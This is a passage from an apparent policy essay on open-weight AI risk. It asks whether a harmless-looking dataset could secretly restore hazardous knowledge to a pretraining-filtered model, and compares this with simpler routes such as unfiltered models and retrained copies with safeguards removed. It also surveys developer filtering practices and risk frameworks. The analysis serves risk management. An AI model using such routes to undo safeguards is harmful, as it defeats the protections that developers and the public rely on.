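A user who switches to another open model gets all of that model's knowledge without having to train anything. The download attracts no attention because many people download the same model for ordinary reasons. A hub is unlikely to remove a popular general-purpose model, and removing it would have a limited effect. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that delisting a model deters many casual users, but that determined ones can still get copies that others have stored or rehosted.

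A retrained copy is the teacher itself, so it has the teacher's full gain in capability. It is easier to recognise as hazardous than the dataset, because anyone can test its knowledge with proxy questions. But model hubs struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. One retrained copy can also serve many people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and released the result, ordinary users need no technical skill.

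A user can put documents in the prompt without retraining the model or using a hub. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* performed almost as well as the unfiltered one when they could read the relevant abstract. But the user or the model has to find the right documents. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than novices. They expect more knowledgeable models to search better too, though they knew of no direct test with large models. Knowledge stored in the weights may therefore help even a user who has a search tool.

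| Route | How much capability arrives | How visible it is | What a hub can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another open model | Everything that model has | An ordinary download | Delist it, though copies remain |
| Retrained copy | The teacher's whole gain | Plain to anyone who tests the model | Delist it, though copies remain |
| Documents in the prompt | Whatever the model can use from them | Private | Nothing, unless it hosts the documents |
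| Hidden dataset | 0% to 48% of the teacher's gain, in Dubiński and colleagues' sampled-text tests of skills | The text looks harmless | Delete it, though models keep what they learned |

The 48% came from a non-standard form of LoRA, and the 0% from the only skill that the base lacked entirely. A willing recipient would also need the right base, the computing power to train it and knowledge of what the dataset contained. Whoever told them that could send the retrained weights instead. The dataset would hide the capability better if hubs policed retrained models strictly, but people can also share weights privately. The dataset is therefore a poor substitute for the weights for anyone who wants the capability.

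### Which open models are filtered

This comparison assumes that capable unfiltered models are available. If every good open model were filtered, the easiest option would disappear and the dataset would look more useful.

gpt-oss is the clearest case of a filtered open model. OpenAI reports in *gpt oss*, its safety documentation for the model, that it reused filters from GPT-4o that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Maiwald and colleagues call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, but most developers publish little about it.

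Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the reports mentioned selecting data for safety. Those on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered it in one to three sentences, those on OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 in a paragraph, and the one on IBM's Granite 3.3 in its own section. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and Llada-8B didn't mention it.

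Probably fewer than six models were filtered for hazardous subjects. Selecting data for safety can mean removing abusive or sexual content, and some of the reports described safety work done after most of the pretraining. But a developer may also filter without reporting it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that none of the developers who reported filtering for safety had described their methods, so outsiders could not judge how large a gap the filters had left.

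For gpt-oss, the gap seems to have been small. OpenAI expected its closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, to do better on biology tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained both models not to refuse and compared them. The two had similar general ability, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as that ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. They added that further training on biology might not bring an attacker quick gains either.

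OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, this version scored only about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 did with web browsing. So by August 2025, people could already download a model that came close to the strongest version of gpt-oss OpenAI could make, and DeepSeek had reported no safety filtering for R1.

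The feared scenario needs a model that is capable, popular with people who fine-tune, and clearly ignorant of the hazardous subject. None of the models described here is known to be all three. The strictly filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had a clear gap in their knowledge of it, but they were too weak to be of much use to anyone.

More recent releases have added to the alternatives. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling models in July 2026, partly on the grounds that models as strong or stronger in dangerous domains could already be downloaded. It calls reducing dangerous knowledge through pretraining data an active research question, and doesn't list filtering among Inkling's safeguards.

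*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal comparison in which a researcher asked several models with search tools a legitimate question about processing clinical samples. The expert colleague who wrote the question gave 85% to the best answers from two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the closed model Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. A single question is only an illustration, but the result suggests that some open models are already useful to specialists.

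The choice is narrower for the hardest scientific work. When Amazon (2026) released its open model Ergo in December, it published scores for seven open models. On the coding test DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, Kimi scored 35.7, Ergo 21.3 and the other five at most 5.7, while the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. Benchmark scores don't show whether a developer filtered its data. But if only one or two open models are good at a kind of work, much of the choice would disappear if their developers filtered.

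Even if new open models were filtered, older unfiltered ones would remain in circulation, because nobody can recall them. A dataset that restored the missing capability to a newer filtered model could add only what that model could do beyond the best unfiltered model already released. That margin is small today, but it would grow if open models kept improving and most of their developers adopted strict filtering.

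### Recipients who never asked for it

Unlike simpler routes, the dataset could reach people who would never knowingly download a dangerous model, such as a company adapting a filtered model to draft contracts.

Possession alone does little harm, because the company has no use for the capability. Someone with harmful intentions would have to get access to the model, discover the capability and find the model more useful than the alternatives. Access could be easy if the company ran a public chatbot, and the company might not watch for virology questions if it believed its model couldn't answer them. But the company may keep records of conversations, whereas a person running an open model on their own computer can ask anything in private. As long as good unfiltered models are available, a malicious user has little reason to look for a contract-drafting tool that can also answer virology questions.

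It is hard to see what someone planning a particular attack would gain from publishing the dataset. They could identify models trained on it, at least where owners list their training data, but they would already have the teacher, which is likely to be better than any of its students, and could give it directly to an accomplice. Someone else might publish the dataset to embarrass a developer that had relied on filtering, or to spread a capability too widely for anyone to contain, though releasing the teacher would serve the second aim better.

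A retrained model can also reach unwitting users if its uploader describes it as something ordinary, and it would give them the full capability rather than a fraction. The dataset's remaining advantage is that it can affect users who start only from the original developer's weights but are less strict about where their training data comes from.

Hidden transfer could also happen by accident. A laboratory might teach a filtered model immunology for vaccine research, then publish a set of everyday answers written by the same model. The fifth premise concerns what advantage the dataset would offer over simpler routes, but here nobody is choosing between routes. The answers would resemble the ones that passed on letter counting, so accidental transfer is plausible, although the evidence that facts can pass this way is much weaker. Any harm would still depend on someone finding the capability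 and misusing it.

Accidental transfer would raise questions about responsibility. Tse and colleagues write that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter the model's capabilities or systemic risk. A company could in principle become a provider without knowing it, though a gain as weak as those in the experiments probably wouldn't count as significant. Bengio and colleagues say it is already unclear who should be held responsible when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes. It would be even less clear if the person modifying the model had no harmful purpose.

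### What developers could no longer assume

The route could matter even if nobody chose it over a simpler one. At present, a developer who trains a filtered model on harmless-looking data can reasonably assume that the model still lacks knowledge of the hazardous subject. If factual knowledge could pass through such data, that assumption would fail, and the developer would have to test the finished model instead of just inspecting the data. Everyone who fine-tunes filtered models would need to do this testing, including the great majority whose data contained nothing hidden.

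Developers already know they can't make this assumption about refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets weakened models' safety training. Filtering was supposed to survive such accidents, so hidden transfer would take away an advantage filtering has over refusal training.

The route would not undermine every decision to release a filtered model. Because others could modify gpt-oss after its release, OpenAI first trained a copy on biology data from human experts and gave it web browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. If it was close to the most capable version anyone could make, the test also covers the hidden dataset, since both the teacher and its students would be fine-tunes of gpt-oss.

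The reply is stronger when a developer's case for release depends on few people being able to undo the filter. A developer might argue that most copies will continue to lack the capability because retraining takes scarce texts and expertise. A dataset that spread the capability to thousands of copies would weaken that argument. Most developers may not have a test like OpenAI's to rely on instead. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss came with published results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

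The reply depends on sampled text passing on useful amounts of factual knowledge, and there is still very little evidence that it does. The reply is a good reason to run better experiments and test some popular datasets, but a weak reason for developers to give up on filtering.

### What risk-management documents say

Three major 2026 documents on managing the risks of open-weight models all recommend filtering training data, with reservations. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but may also remove beneficial abilities. Casper and colleagues find that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for dispositions such as toxicity. They don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

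Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They say filtering is durable because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". A user can't reactivate such a capability but can still teach it to the model, and in the feared scenario a dataset does this without the user's knowledge. They don't treat filtering as sufficient, and recommend combining it with other defences.

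Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it by modifying it, rather than by how it behaves on release. They also warn that when many products share a few bases, a flaw in one base spreads to every product built on it. The same concentration would help the hidden dataset spread the capability, even though the base would have no flaw of its own. The more popular the base, the more fine-tunes could absorb the capability.

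Monitoring appears least promising in the documents, because developers can't see what happens to a model after release. Tse and colleagues regard model hubs as the main remaining place for oversight, but note that restrictions on a model's use often get lost when someone uploads a modified version.

Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's base from its weights. These could help investigators find the models most likely to have absorbed a capability from a known dataset, although covering a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current techniques. Because the methods trace weights, they can't show which fine-tunes trained on the data. The paper leaves data tracing out of scope because it isn't specific to open-weight models. Subliminal learning weakens that reason, since a dataset's effect can depend on whether its author and users started from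 the same base model.

None of the documents discusses the hidden dataset when covering open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues' section on such models mentions nothing like it. Tse and colleagues list distillation among the ways to tamper with a model, and separately warn that benign data can erode safety training, but they don't consider benign-looking data that adds a capability. Their framework appeared in November 2026, only a month after the first reports that skills could pass between language models in this way.

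Casper and colleagues come closest, asking whether "unsafe capabilities emerge from benign data approved by data filtering pipelines". The research they cite on this point mostly concerns models that piece together a conclusion from hints scattered through their training text. In that case, a sufficiently careful reader could in principle find the information in the text. They don't cite Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning, but they call for experiments on how much innocuous data, and what kind, a model would need to learn something dangerous, and how the answer changes with scale. The same experiments would test the second and third premises of the feared scenario.

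Tse and colleagues' framework also includes a rule that developers should retest a model whenever its training data changes materially, instead of relying on earlier safety results. The rule applies whether or not the new data looks dangerous, and it would help if people who fine-tune models followed it.
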